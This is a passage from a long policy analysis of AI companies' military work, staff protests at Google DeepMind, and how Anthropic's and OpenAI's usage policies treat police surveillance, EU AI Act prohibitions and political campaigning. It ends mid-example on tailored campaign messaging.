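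IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Google signed the agreement within hours of receiving the letter. The agreement allows any lawful use, and legal experts consider its wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons unenforceable. Signatures on the letter kept rising afterwards, to about a thousand. A memo told staff that Google "proudly" worked with the American military, but a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it did not acknowledge the agreement and that many colleagues had not heard of the agreement or the letter.

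In May DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 people at the London office. They want Google to restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. The Communication Workers Union said that 98 per cent of its voting members at DeepMind supported the bid, but this is weak evidence of their colleagues' views, since people who join a union during a dispute are likely to favour the dispute. Google replied that its general staff had held no vote, Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The organisers also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving products such as Gemini, Google's main model.

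### Alex Turner's campaign

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a campaign works. In it, Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, describes his own unsuccessful campaign. He began in January, after federal agents had shot two people dead, by objecting to Google's sales of cloud services to American immigration agencies. He turned his attention to the Pentagon when its dispute with Anthropic broke out.

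Turner didn't expect Google to care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned. He thought a few nearly irreplaceable people did the most to advance its AI work, and that the threat of losing even one of them might change Pichai's mind. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Focusing on one person also had a tactical advantage, because if several stars threatened to leave, Pichai could offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest would back down.

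About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. In it, he requested protection only for Americans, to match Anthropic's limits, and he later regretted conceding so much before negotiations began. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did other Google researchers, nearly half of whom Turner says he recruited.

The brief seems to have affected how the Pentagon saw Google as a supplier. Turner quotes a New York Times report from that month in which people familiar with the discussions said that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the signatures had added to their worry. The Maven protest therefore still counted against Google eight years later. This may not have helped the protesters, though, because a customer who fears that a supplier will back out has good reason to insist on a contract that prevents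 this. According to Turner, Google's contract gave it no veto and obliged it to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page framework for military contracts. It would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not suspected of anything, but allowed work such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud business, would have advised on each contract and could have delayed it by at most ten days. Pichai could have overruled the body, but Google would have had to disclose this to its AI staff in an annual report.

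Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, asked Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. By Turner's account, they passed him to their subordinates, who liked it but expected an answer to take months. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that Google told Business Insider it had been receptive to his ideas. Both accounts could be true, since Google could have been receptive without reading the proposal in time.

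Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, since the deal contained no binding limits. That is weak evidence. Dean may have pressed Pichai in private and failed, and Turner himself concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, in which case Google could only have walked away. His criticism of the policy of keeping "a seat at the table" is more persuasive. Hassabis had once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board and later concluded that boards probably fail in a crisis, so that it is better for people with good values to be in the room. Turner replies that a person in the room faces the same pressures as a board, plus his own shares and friendships, and that no outsider can see what he does. Hassabis might answer that nobody knows what terms Google would have accepted without him. (Turner does credit Google's internal ethics review with stopping a bid for a drone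 contract, so some influence from inside the company seems to have worked.)

### Leaving

Turner resigned in June without another job. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, who wrote that management had "lost its moral compass". Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reports that he called his decision "unavoidable".

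Dean left in August. Turner welcomed this as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but admitted that nothing public connected it with the Pentagon. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) places the departure amid wider troubles at DeepMind, and several other prominent researchers left at the same time. This evidence is not enough to count him among the protesters.

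Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and began to doubt her employer when she learned about Nimbus. The day after the Pentagon deal became known, she stopped working, using up sick leave and holidays, and in October she resigned in protest. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with the researchers who have quit because they fear AI will one day turn on humanity. Liguori objected to what Google was already selling. In her farewell letter she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

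None of these resignations is known to have changed a contract. Turner had predicted this, and it would be odd to blame him or Liguori for it, because neither resigned mainly as a tactic. Liguori said she could not keep working for a company that was going to help kill people. George the chemist had the same reason for turning down the job at the weapons laboratory, and it holds whether or not the laboratory closes.

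### What AI workers think of defence work

One organiser of the April letter told The Irish Times that there was "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind". The signatures don't establish this. About 225 of the 560 signatories, or two-fifths, were from DeepMind, which had roughly 4,000 staff in 2024, judging by figures from that year's letter. In Google as a whole, about 600 of nearly 195,000 employees had signed by the time of the deal, or three in every thousand. The Maven petition had attracted several times as many people when the company was about half the size. Some who agreed with the April letter will have kept quiet for fear of their managers, and others never saw it, so the count underestimates the opposition, but the views of most employees remain unknown.

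Surveys suggest these views are mixed. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked 160 American AI professionals how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Roughly three-quarters were positive or neutral. The attractions included interesting problems and resources they could not get elsewhere. The most common objection was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work.

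Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. A majority strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer opposed work on military logistics. Researchers apparently distinguish weapons from other military work, as OpenAI has since 2024. Both surveys are several years old, and neither specifically sampled staff at today's frontier developers.

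Some people in the industry are enthusiastic about military work. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, as reserve officers in a new unit of technical advisers. Hassabis, who signed the 2018 pledge, has argued that the world has changed since then and that American technology companies have a duty to help defend their country. Employees who agree with him have little reason to write open letters, since the company is already doing what they want. Protest therefore gives a distorted picture of what staff think. A manager who gave in to every petition might be overruling a silent majority, though no manager can claim to have that majority's support without asking the staff.

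### Why some protests worked

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributed the early victories to AI researchers' bargaining power, which came from being scarce and expensive, and to their shared knowledge and values, which helped them act together as a community. Both have weakened at Google. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had made staff more cautious, that companies now hope AI will replace engineers, and that after 2018 Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Fewer researchers also now have the bargaining power that comes from scarcity. Competitors will pay enormous sums for a few top researchers, but those who can get a large bonus for staying are harder to recruit to a protest.

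Scarcity can't explain the Microsoft case, where most of the protesters were ordinary employees whom the company was willing to dismiss. A comparison of the main campaigns suggests other conditions.

| Campaign | Could staff point to a particular use? | Was there a published rule to invoke? | Dismissals | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Yes, drone footage | No | None known | Google left the project and adopted its principles |
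| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | Only from disputed reports | Yes, the AI Principles | About 50 | Nothing visible |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | Yes, after the press investigation | Yes, the ban on mass surveillance | Several | One unit lost some services |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | No, but staff could read the terms it had published | Yes, its stated red lines | None known | A tighter limit on domestic surveillance |
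| Google, April 2026 | No, the work is classified | No, Google had deleted its pledges | None known | Nothing binding |

A protest seems most likely to succeed when it concerns a particular, documented use. Microsoft could keep disputing a general charge of complicity, but an archive of a whole population's phone calls was hard to defend. A narrow complaint is also easier to satisfy, because the company can withdraw one service or let one small contract expire and keep the customer. The staff who wrote to Pichai in April had to ask him to give up all classified work, since they could not know what any of it would be. If the Pentagon misuses Gemini on a secret network, reporters will have a much harder time finding out than they did with Unit 8200.

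A published rule also helps, because employees can accuse management of breaking it. It isn't enough by itself, as DeepMind staff found in 2024 when they invoked the AI Principles without proof of a breach. By April 2026 they could no longer accuse Google of breaking its pledge on weapons, because the company had withdrawn it 14 months earlier. A company that expects protests therefore has a reason to keep its usage policy or principles vague.

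By 2026, refusing had become much more dangerous for Google than in 2018, when it lost a small contract and the chance of larger ones. Its managers had just watched the government try to drive Anthropic out of the defence market and frighten off its other customers. A thousand signatures, or even the loss of a director, did Google much less harm than similar treatment would have. The managers could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. Dismissals frighten people, but they can't be decisive, because Microsoft dismissed protesters and then gave way on part of what they wanted. The existence of rival suppliers can't be decisive either, because the Pentagon found others for Maven after Google left in 2018.

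This may be why the DeepMind unions have asked for an individual right to refuse, which no earlier petition on this list secured. Google could grant it without breaking any contract, and the Pentagon would still get its models. It would do nothing for the people the weapons are aimed at, but it would have let an engineer in Liguori's position return to her work on electrical grids. Even that would be hard to arrange for people who work on Gemini itself, because the model that drafts a schoolchild's essay is the same one that Google delivers to the classified network.

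## Which kinds of surveillance do developers refuse to support?

In their 2026 letters, staff asked for a limit on mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public policies now go well beyond that and restrict ordinary police work, including tracking a single suspect.

### Anthropic and the police

Anthropic's 2023 ban on police work made exceptions for American agencies. They could use its AI for office tasks such as summarising documents. They could also analyse data to find missing people, or for "other applications" that did not impair anyone's liberty or human rights. Read literally, this last exception made the ban less strict than it appeared, because it allowed almost any harmless analysis.

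Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced a revision that extended the exceptions to police forces in more countries. The revision also banned building systems that infer people's emotions, and Anthropic gave interrogation as an example. Users could no longer identify content for a government to censor, or use biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice, to infer traits like race or religion. Anthropic also narrowed "other applications" to "other related applications", which closed most of the loophole.

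The next revision took effect in September 2025. Anthropic explained that its list of exceptions had sometimes confused people, and claimed that the clearer language "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quoted three of the revised clauses, on criminal justice decisions, tracking without consent and censorship. All three match the 2024 wording exactly, so the claim is credible for them. But the heading changed from law enforcement as a whole to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes". That suggests police may now do anything the list doesn't mention, whereas the old policy allowed only the listed exceptions.

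Anthropic's current policy differs in substance from its 2024 version. It no longer has a rule against helping a police force plan traffic for a football match, which is operational work that the 2024 exceptions did not cover. Other rules have become stricter. Tracking now includes "analysis of previously collected data" and monitoring in police investigations. The rule on criminal justice decisions, which used to cover parole and sentencing, now covers every stage from the opening of an investigation.

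Anthropic's policy no longer has an exception for missing people. In 2023, an American detective could use Claude to work out from phone and bank records where a lost hiker might be. The current policy forbids tracking anyone's location without consent, which a lost hiker can't give. Anthropic surely doesn't object to finding her and might well overlook the breach, but a cautious police lawyer would have to advise against using Claude this way.

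Anthropic has weakened its rule on social scoring. Until at least June 2024, it banned any scoring of people for trustworthiness or social behaviour. It now bans such scoring only "without notification or their consent", so a city that tells its residents it is scoring them may be within the rules.

### What comes from European law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain AI practices. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists eight of them for customers. In the table, "wider" means the company forbids more than the Act does.

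| Article 5 bans | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation that impairs decisions and is likely to cause harm | Wider: no likely harm needed | Wider: no likely harm needed |
| Exploiting age, disability or hardship in a way likely to cause significant harm | Wider: any exploiting of vulnerabilities | Similar: the practice must be deceptive or abusive |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Wider: any classifying of people by social behaviour or personal traits | Different: scoring without notice or consent |
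| Predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | Same | Wider: all predictive policing |
| Face databases built by untargeted scraping | Wider: any face database without consent | Wider: any collection of biometric data without permission |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Same | Wider: anywhere, with the same exceptions |
| Inferring race, beliefs or sexuality from biometric data, with some room for lawful police use | Wider: no exception for police | Wider: no exception for police |
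| Live biometric identification in public places by police, with exceptions | Wider: binds everybody, no exceptions | Wider: live or later, unless the person consents |

OpenAI tells customers to obey Article 5 of the EU AI Act if they are located or established in the EU, but its usage policy applies everywhere. A call centre in Manila is therefore not allowed to use ChatGPT to judge its workers' moods, even though no European law applies to it. OpenAI clearly borrowed this rule from the Act. It recorded in its changelog for 29 January 2025 that it had clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws", four days before Article 5 began to apply. The rule also has exactly the same limits as the Act, so the call centre may apparently use ChatGPT to judge its callers' moods. This is odd because OpenAI has its own objection to reading emotions.

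Anthropic borrowed too. The traits that it forbids users to infer from biometric data include trade union membership, which an American company drafting from scratch would hardly have thought of, and the list runs in the same order as the Act's. But Anthropic went further on emotions, where its concern about interrogation has no counterpart in the European rule on workplaces and schools. It had also banned social scoring and predictive policing by 2023, before the Act became law. (Drafts of the Act had been public for two years, so this doesn't prove independence.)

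The companies' wish to follow one strict law everywhere could explain why they copied its rules, but not why they dropped some of its exceptions. European law allows police to scan a crowd for an abducted child in some circumstances, while OpenAI says that users may "never" identify people this way. OpenAI may have judged the practice more harmful than European legislators did, or it may only have wanted shorter wording. It can make exceptions for approved partners, so in practice a police force has to persuade OpenAI as well as satisfy the law.

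Anthropic's ban on censorship for governments has no equivalent in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Anthropic allows content moderation, so a social network may use Claude to find posts that break its own rules, but a ministry may not use it to find posts to suppress. The ban applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, so a German official who used Claude to look for illegal Nazi propaganda would seem to be breaking the policy while enforcing German law. Although the rules on biometrics come from the EU, the ban on censorship seems to reflect a more American distrust of governments that police speech.

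### A suspect's messages

Suppose the police get a warrant for the phone of a man suspected of fraud. The phone holds 40,000 messages, and a detective wants a summary of who discussed the missing money and when. A human officer could lawfully read all the messages.

Anthropic's early rules left it unclear whether police could use its models to summarize a fraud suspect's communications. In 2023 they permitted "document summarization" for American police, but only as an example of back-office work, which doesn't include reading evidence in a live case. The current rules are much clearer. They forbid analyzing a suspect's previously collected communications without consent in a police investigation. They also forbid suggesting whom to investigate, which the summary would do if it pointed out an accomplice. Police could cite the permission for "legal research and analysis", but this most naturally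 means looking up the law on fraud, and it doesn't cover purposes that Anthropic prohibits elsewhere.

Under OpenAI's policy, the detective's force must first ask for approval, a requirement that has applied to law enforcement only since November 2026. The policy also forbids people to use private information to monitor or profile others "without their authorization". The suspect has not given it, so the force would probably need an exception as well. It has a good chance of getting one, because OpenAI accepts in its principles for national security and law enforcement that states need to collect information for policing under appropriate limits, and it does not rule out investigations. OpenAI would insist that an officer, not the model, decide whether the evidence justifies an arrest.

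Anthropic's refusal is hard to defend here as protection of privacy. A judge has already weighed the man's privacy against the investigation, and it's unclear why he should mind a machine reading his messages more than a roomful of detectives reading them. There are two better reasons for caution. The first is that a summary may leave out the one message that clears him, though human review would reduce that risk. The second is that if reading a phone takes almost no work, police may ask for warrants on a thousand phones where they used to ask for one. This second reason supports a limit on scale, which Anthropic's rule doesn't contain.

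Small differences in the facts change the answer. If the messages are complaints that the public sent to the force, sorting them by subject doesn't involve tracking anyone, and both companies' privacy rules would probably permit it. If a woman hands over her own phone to show that a former partner is harassing her, she has consented to the analysis, but he hasn't. Anthropic's clause seems to forbid tracing his conduct through her messages, even though the clause ought to protect her.

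### The agencies' complaint in 2025

American agencies encountered these rules well before the Pentagon dispute. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, said the company would not make an exception for tasks such as surveillance of American citizens. The rules limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use Claude. This was especially awkward for contractors because in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

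The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons, and of keeping the terms vague so that it could interpret them broadly. One complained that the company was making a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs.

Anthropic declined to comment to Albergotti. A representative told Gizmodo that the company had built a special version of Claude for the intelligence community and made it available throughout that community, but this did not explain why the police could not have the same freedom. Anthropic's August 2025 post had named surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring as continuing concerns but did not argue for them. Amodei later defended the red line, but his defence concerned mass surveillance and so does not explain why Claude should not be used to surveil a single FBI suspect.

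The charge of political bias is weak. Anthropic had restricted police use since 2023, under a different president, and Albergotti noted that its position had long been in effect. The officials had a better case on vagueness. Anthropic did not define domestic surveillance, whereas OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring" at the time suggested that police with legal authority could monitor people. Still, Anthropic's rule was more broad than vague, because "without their consent" is a clear phrase and police do not ask suspects for permission before following them.

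The official was right that Anthropic had made a moral judgement. Gizmodo answered that the judgement was partly legal, since the police have carried out surveillance without warrants before and a company might want to avoid being involved. That would justify refusing to help with searches without a warrant, but Anthropic also refused to help with searches that had a warrant.

Albergotti added that Microsoft doesn't care whether an agency uses Excel to count weapons or pencils. The comparison has limits because a spreadsheet stores what an officer has found, while a model can interpret the evidence, so its maker contributes more to the result. Microsoft also restricts the use of its cloud services, and a week later it cut off an Israeli unit.

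### Whose privacy is "domestic"?

Anthropic's general policy protects "a person" from tracking, whatever their nationality. But if a government negotiates an exception, Anthropic may permit foreign intelligence analysis while still banning domestic surveillance. So the policy protects a Kenyan from tracking by a private detective in Ohio, but perhaps not by an American intelligence agency.

Developers also disagree about who counts as domestic. The amendment to OpenAI's Pentagon contract, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, rules out intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In American law a "U.S. person" is generally a citizen or permanent resident, which excludes students on temporary visas and undocumented migrants. In July 2026 OpenAI used a broader definition of domestic mass surveillance that includes both groups: a government's surveillance of "its own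 population or other people within its jurisdiction". The difference would matter most for an agency like ICE, which mainly watches people who are not U.S. persons.

OpenAI defines mass surveillance by conduct, such as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring or retaliation against people for exercising their rights, and sets no threshold for the number of people monitored. Monitoring every phone in a country would be mass surveillance in the ordinary sense, but it might not meet OpenAI's definition if a legislature authorised it and attached some limits.

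Developers' refusals give foreigners abroad very little protection from surveillance. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports "lawful foreign intelligence", but lawfulness is a weak condition. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* explains that American law permits both targeted and mass surveillance of foreigners in their own countries, and that courts have broadly refused to let anyone challenge the government's claim to this power. Anthropic considers an agency's safeguards and democratic oversight before it grants an exception, but its published criteria don't mention the privacy of the people the agency watches.

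What counts as "domestic" also depends on the customer's country. If British and American agencies both used ChatGPT, each could monitor the other's population and pass on what it learned. OpenAI forbids using its tools to evade legal constraints, which should cover a deliberate swap, but perhaps not routine intelligence sharing between allies.

Commercial data makes the boundary even harder to apply. Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* cites a 2022 report by Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, as evidence that agencies already collect commercially available information. A broker's file of phone locations isn't sorted by nationality, so an agency that buys it to follow foreign agents may also get the movements of millions of Americans it didn't set out to watch. OpenAI's Pentagon contract forbids intentional surveillance with such data, so its effect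 depends largely on what an analyst may do with records the agency bought for another purpose. EFF also doubts that the clause's reference to applicable laws restrains the government much, since the government has its own view of what those laws allow.

Anthropic's general policy handles bought data better, because it covers data that somebody else has already collected. Its exception for tracking that people "have agreed to", such as an app where the user has opted in, may leave a gap. Many people share their location with a weather app, and a broker could claim that they also agreed to how the data was used afterwards. But they shared it to get a forecast, and treating that as consent to police tracking would be a poor reading of the exception.

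### Do fellow citizens come first?

A limit that protects only people at home needs a defence, since a phone tap in Nairobi invades privacy as much as one in Chicago. The best defence is that a government has more power over people at home. It can arrest, prosecute and tax them, and its officials can use surveillance to find critics and stay in office. American surveillance of Kenyans may wrong them, but it's unlikely to help a president win an American election. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it warns that mass domestic surveillance can undermine the relationship on which democratic accountability depends.

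Arguably, a government owes its citizens special protection in return for the taxes and obedience they owe it, much as parents owe more to their own children than to other people's. Foreign intelligence can be part of that protection, because a state has few other ways to learn that a hostile army is preparing to attack.

Human-rights advocates reply that people have a right to privacy because they are people. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that "no one" shall suffer arbitrary interference with it, and makes no exception for foreigners. Parents' special duties to their children allow them to feed those children first, but not to steal from the neighbours' children. Similarly, a government may spend more on protecting its own citizens, but that doesn't entitle it to read foreigners' letters at will. Surveillance can also seriously harm foreigners, since an agency may pass their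 messages to a repressive ally or use their locations to choose targets, and they can't vote against the government responsible.

Even if governments have special duties to their citizens, it doesn't follow that OpenAI does. It sells to people all over the world and says that its "duty is to all of humanity". It answers to American institutions, which may be a reason to defer to American law, but it already refuses to support some lawful surveillance of Americans, so it doesn't defer to that law completely.

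The argument from power therefore justifies an especially strict rule at home, but it doesn't justify the lack of a rule abroad. Spying on a foreign general is much easier to defend as protection for citizens than recording the calls of an entire foreign city, where nearly everyone recorded threatens nobody. A developer could permit the first and refuse the second by dropping the word "domestic" and forbidding mass surveillance of any population. Microsoft relied on a rule of that kind when it withdrew services from the Israeli unit. If its rule had banned only domestic surveillance, it would first have had to decide whether Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank live within Israel's jurisdiction.

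## Why do some developers bar political campaigning and others only deception?

Political campaigns also collect data about people to decide whom to approach and what to say. A language model can help by sorting voters, writing to each of them and answering their replies. OpenAI forbids most of this work even if every message is honest. Anthropic once forbade more than OpenAI does now, but today it mainly forbids deception.

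### OpenAI's path to a general ban

In March 2023, OpenAI's policy barred users from producing campaign material in high volumes or aiming it at particular demographic groups. It also banned chatbots that engaged in political advocacy. These rules still allowed a volunteer to get help with one leaflet for the whole town.

In January 2024, at the start of a year with many elections, OpenAI said people could not use its models to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying. It said it was still working out how effective its tools were at personalised persuasion and would keep the restriction until it knew more. It also banned chatbots that pretended to be real people, such as candidates.

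A test case came within days. The start-up Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman running for president. Its client was a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums to support a candidate but may not coordinate with his campaign. OpenAI cut Delphi off from its platform, according to a Washington Post report cited in *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, which OpenAI could not withdraw.

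Dean.Bot told visitors that it was an AI, so "misinformation" only partly describes it. The notice made clear that Phillips himself wasn't typing, but visitors could still believe he held views that the bot had made up for him. A candidate can't disown such views the way he can disown a clumsy leaflet, because he can't read thousands of private chats to find out what the bot has promised on his behalf.

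By October 2025 OpenAI had shortened the rule to a ban, for all users, on "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. The rule no longer mentioned volume or targeting, so the volunteer's single leaflet now seemed to break it.

OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* has since narrowed the ban again, to roughly what the company objected to in 2023. It defines campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate may use ChatGPT to draft her speech, suggest slogans and summarise the polls, but not to write campaign emails, personalise advertisements, decide which voter should get which message, or run a chatbot for the public. Individualised messages remain forbidden even if a person checks each one before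 it goes out.

OpenAI's policy presumably treats a mass-printed campaign leaflet as scaled messaging, yet it allows a candidate to read the same words aloud from a stage. The reason seems to be that a speaker takes responsibility for the words and can give only so many speeches in a day. But a photocopier can already make ten thousand copies of one leaflet, whereas a language model can write ten thousand different ones, so the ban on individualised messages is much better targeted than a ban on ordinary ones.

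The definition also leaves out issues that aren't on the ballot. A leaflet against the death penalty wouldn't count as campaigning in that case, though it might count as lobbying, which the help page doesn't define. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI itself endorses two bills before Congress. A small charity that wanted ChatGPT's help writing a similar endorsement couldn't tell from the help page whether this was permitted.

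One of those bills would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. OpenAI is asking Congress to forbid only deception, while it also forbids its own customers much honest campaigning. This is consistent if a supplier may be stricter than a legislature, but it suggests that OpenAI doesn't think honest AI campaigning is wrong in itself. The reason it now gives for its own limits is also provisional. OpenAI says they are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI", but it doesn't say how anyone would recognise that they had adapted.

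### Anthropic's path to a narrower one

In 2023 Anthropic listed "political advocacy or lobbying" among its prohibited business uses, along with targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums. The list did not apply to private users. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) nevertheless said that the company did not allow "anyone" to use Claude for targeted political campaigns, and that candidates could not build chatbots that pretended to be them. Anthropic described this as a cautious approach to a new technology.

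The June 2024 policy extended the ban to private users and made it far broader. Anthropic told everyone not to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and it counted direct communication with officials as lobbying. Read literally, this stopped a pensioner from asking Claude to help her write to the council about a bus route, and a teenager from asking for help with an essay arguing for votes at sixteen. Anthropic presented the change as a clearer definition of things it had "consistently prohibited", but the earlier ban had applied to campaign firms and not to private users.

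Fifteen months later Anthropic dropped the general ban. It explained that, according to users, the ban had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic still described the risks that had justified the ban as prominent, but it now gave more weight to the honest work it had been turning away.

Anthropic now treats some campaign work as something Claude should do. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. It gives "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request, so a model that refused to write an honest campaign leaflet would score lower.

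### What happened to the ban on voter targeting

In its 2025 revision, Anthropic kept one restriction unrelated to deception, a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", and named targeted campaigning in the section heading. The current text, which took effect nine days after the American midterm elections, contains neither that clause nor those words in the heading.

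Anthropic could have moved the ban elsewhere, but none of the other clauses replaces it:

- A new section on deceptive campaigns covers fake accounts, hidden sponsors and the like. An openly sponsored message to a carefully chosen voter is none of these.
- The privacy section restricts building profiles for sale or disclosure to third parties, but only in furtherance of a use that the policy already prohibits. Voter targeting is no longer such a use.
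- The ban on tracking people without consent would stop a campaign from studying a woman's social media posts to find out what scared her. It probably would not stop one that worked from the electoral roll and her answers on the doorstep.
- The policy also prohibits products that use manipulative techniques to "distort behavior by impairing decision-making", which would catch only the worst messages.

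Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help article that accompanied the 2025 revision, goes a little further. It tells users not to have agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) compile profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. But this guidance is illustrative and doesn't mention elections.

Anthropic dropped the ban, although other rules still prohibit parts of the conduct. This was more than a clarification, since it permitted something that campaigns very much want to do. Anthropic gives no reason in the policy, though there may be a good one. Campaigns have long chosen which doors to knock on, and a rule based on where the data came from may be fairer than one against targeting as such. Anthropic could easily have said so if that was its reasoning.

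An honest leaflet for a candidate and a truthful message that a campaign tailors to one voter best illustrate the effect of each version.

| Published rule | Honest leaflet | Truthful tailored message |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Allowed in small numbers | Barred |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No applications for campaigning | No applications for campaigning |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Barred as scaled messaging | Barred, even with human review |
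| Anthropic, September 2023 | Barred for businesses | Barred for businesses |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Barred | Barred |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allowed | Barred |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allowed | Allowed, unless it manipulates or relies on tracking |

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google limited which election questions its chatbot would answer, but its usage policy didn't restrict political content. It announced the limits in December 2023, and during 2024 Gemini sent people who asked about candidates to Google Search. A party worker could therefore use Google's models to write a leaflet, even though a voter couldn't find out from Gemini who was standing.

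The restriction protected voters from errors, which were a real danger at the time. Anthropic also directed American users to an outside voting guide in 2024, because its model could invent facts and knew little about current elections. That reason is weaker now that Claude can search the web for election news and OpenAI shows live vote counts from the Associated Press in ChatGPT.

Meta's Llama licence forbids deception, such as passing off the model's output as human, but not campaigning. Meta was stricter about its own advertising business, and in November 2023 it barred political advertisers from using its new generative AI tools to make advertisements. OpenAI goes further and refuses all political advertisements on its own platform. xAI's 2025 policy required users in general terms to obey the law and not to harm people, and had no separate rule on campaigning.

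### Access, neutrality and speech

A candidate for a town council may have no staff and no money for a consultant. A model that drafts her leaflets for a few pounds helps her compete with an opponent who has a press office. OpenAI's rule removes much of that benefit. It allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for internal briefings and data analysis, which are most useful to campaigns that already employ people to turn the analysis into messages.

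Giving every campaign the same permission doesn't make them equally powerful, though. If anyone may send a million individual messages, the richest campaign will send the most. A developer that cared about equality could let small campaigns use its model for leaflets but cap the volume, as OpenAI's 2023 rule more or less did.

Both companies also want to be neutral, which a supplier can attempt by refusing every campaign or by helping every campaign equally well. OpenAI's refusal is easier to apply evenly, because the company needn't compare the quality of what it writes for the left and the right. Anthropic has to show that Claude doesn't write better for the side it prefers. Anthropic's own test of even-handedness penalises a model for defending one view at length and the other in a single sentence, and the company reports scores of 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.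 Those scores are encouraging, but a model that discusses both views in equal depth could still give one side more help in winning an election.

A rule against deception creates another difficulty for a neutral supplier. Anthropic forbids false or misleading information about candidates, parties and policies, so somebody has to decide what is misleading. A leaflet with the wrong polling date is easy to condemn, but "her plan will destroy jobs" is much harder to rule on, because one economist may think it a fair forecast and another may call it nonsense. OpenAI forbids deceit too, but it has fewer leaflets to judge because it refuses most of them regardless of their accuracy.

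However, the ban doesn't affect all campaigns equally. Incumbents are already well known, so they lose less when campaigning becomes more expensive. A developer may also have a stake in the result, for instance when a ballot measure would regulate AI companies. Its refusal to help either side then protects whichever side is already ahead.

The strongest objection to a general ban is based on free speech. Democracies protect political advocacy more carefully than other speech because voters can't judge a government if its critics can't reach them. OpenAI's ban violates nobody's legal rights, since the First Amendment restrains the American government, not software companies, and people can still write campaign material without AI. But a developer that lets its assistant help sell soap but not help oppose a mayor has strange priorities. The concern grows as more people use such tools for all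 their writing.

One argument for banning campaigning is that it protects voters from manipulation. OpenAI puts its ban under the heading "Empower people" and explains that people should be able to make decisions about their lives and communities. That is a good reason to forbid deceiving voters, but it is a reason to forbid giving them arguments only if something about the way AI argues undermines their ability to decide.

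### A truthful message to a frightened voter

Deceiving someone means deliberately causing them to believe something false. Deception is one way to persuade, or change someone's mind, but people can also persuade with only facts and sound arguments. Manipulation works by bypassing a person's judgement, for example by creating panic, and doesn't require false statements.

Suppose a canvasser has recorded that a 71-year-old woman who lives alone is afraid of burglars. The campaign has a model write to her: "There were fourteen burglaries within a mile of your home last year. Mr Hale voted against hiring more police." Both sentences are true. Her neighbour, who has young children, gets a message about Mr Hale's record on schools.

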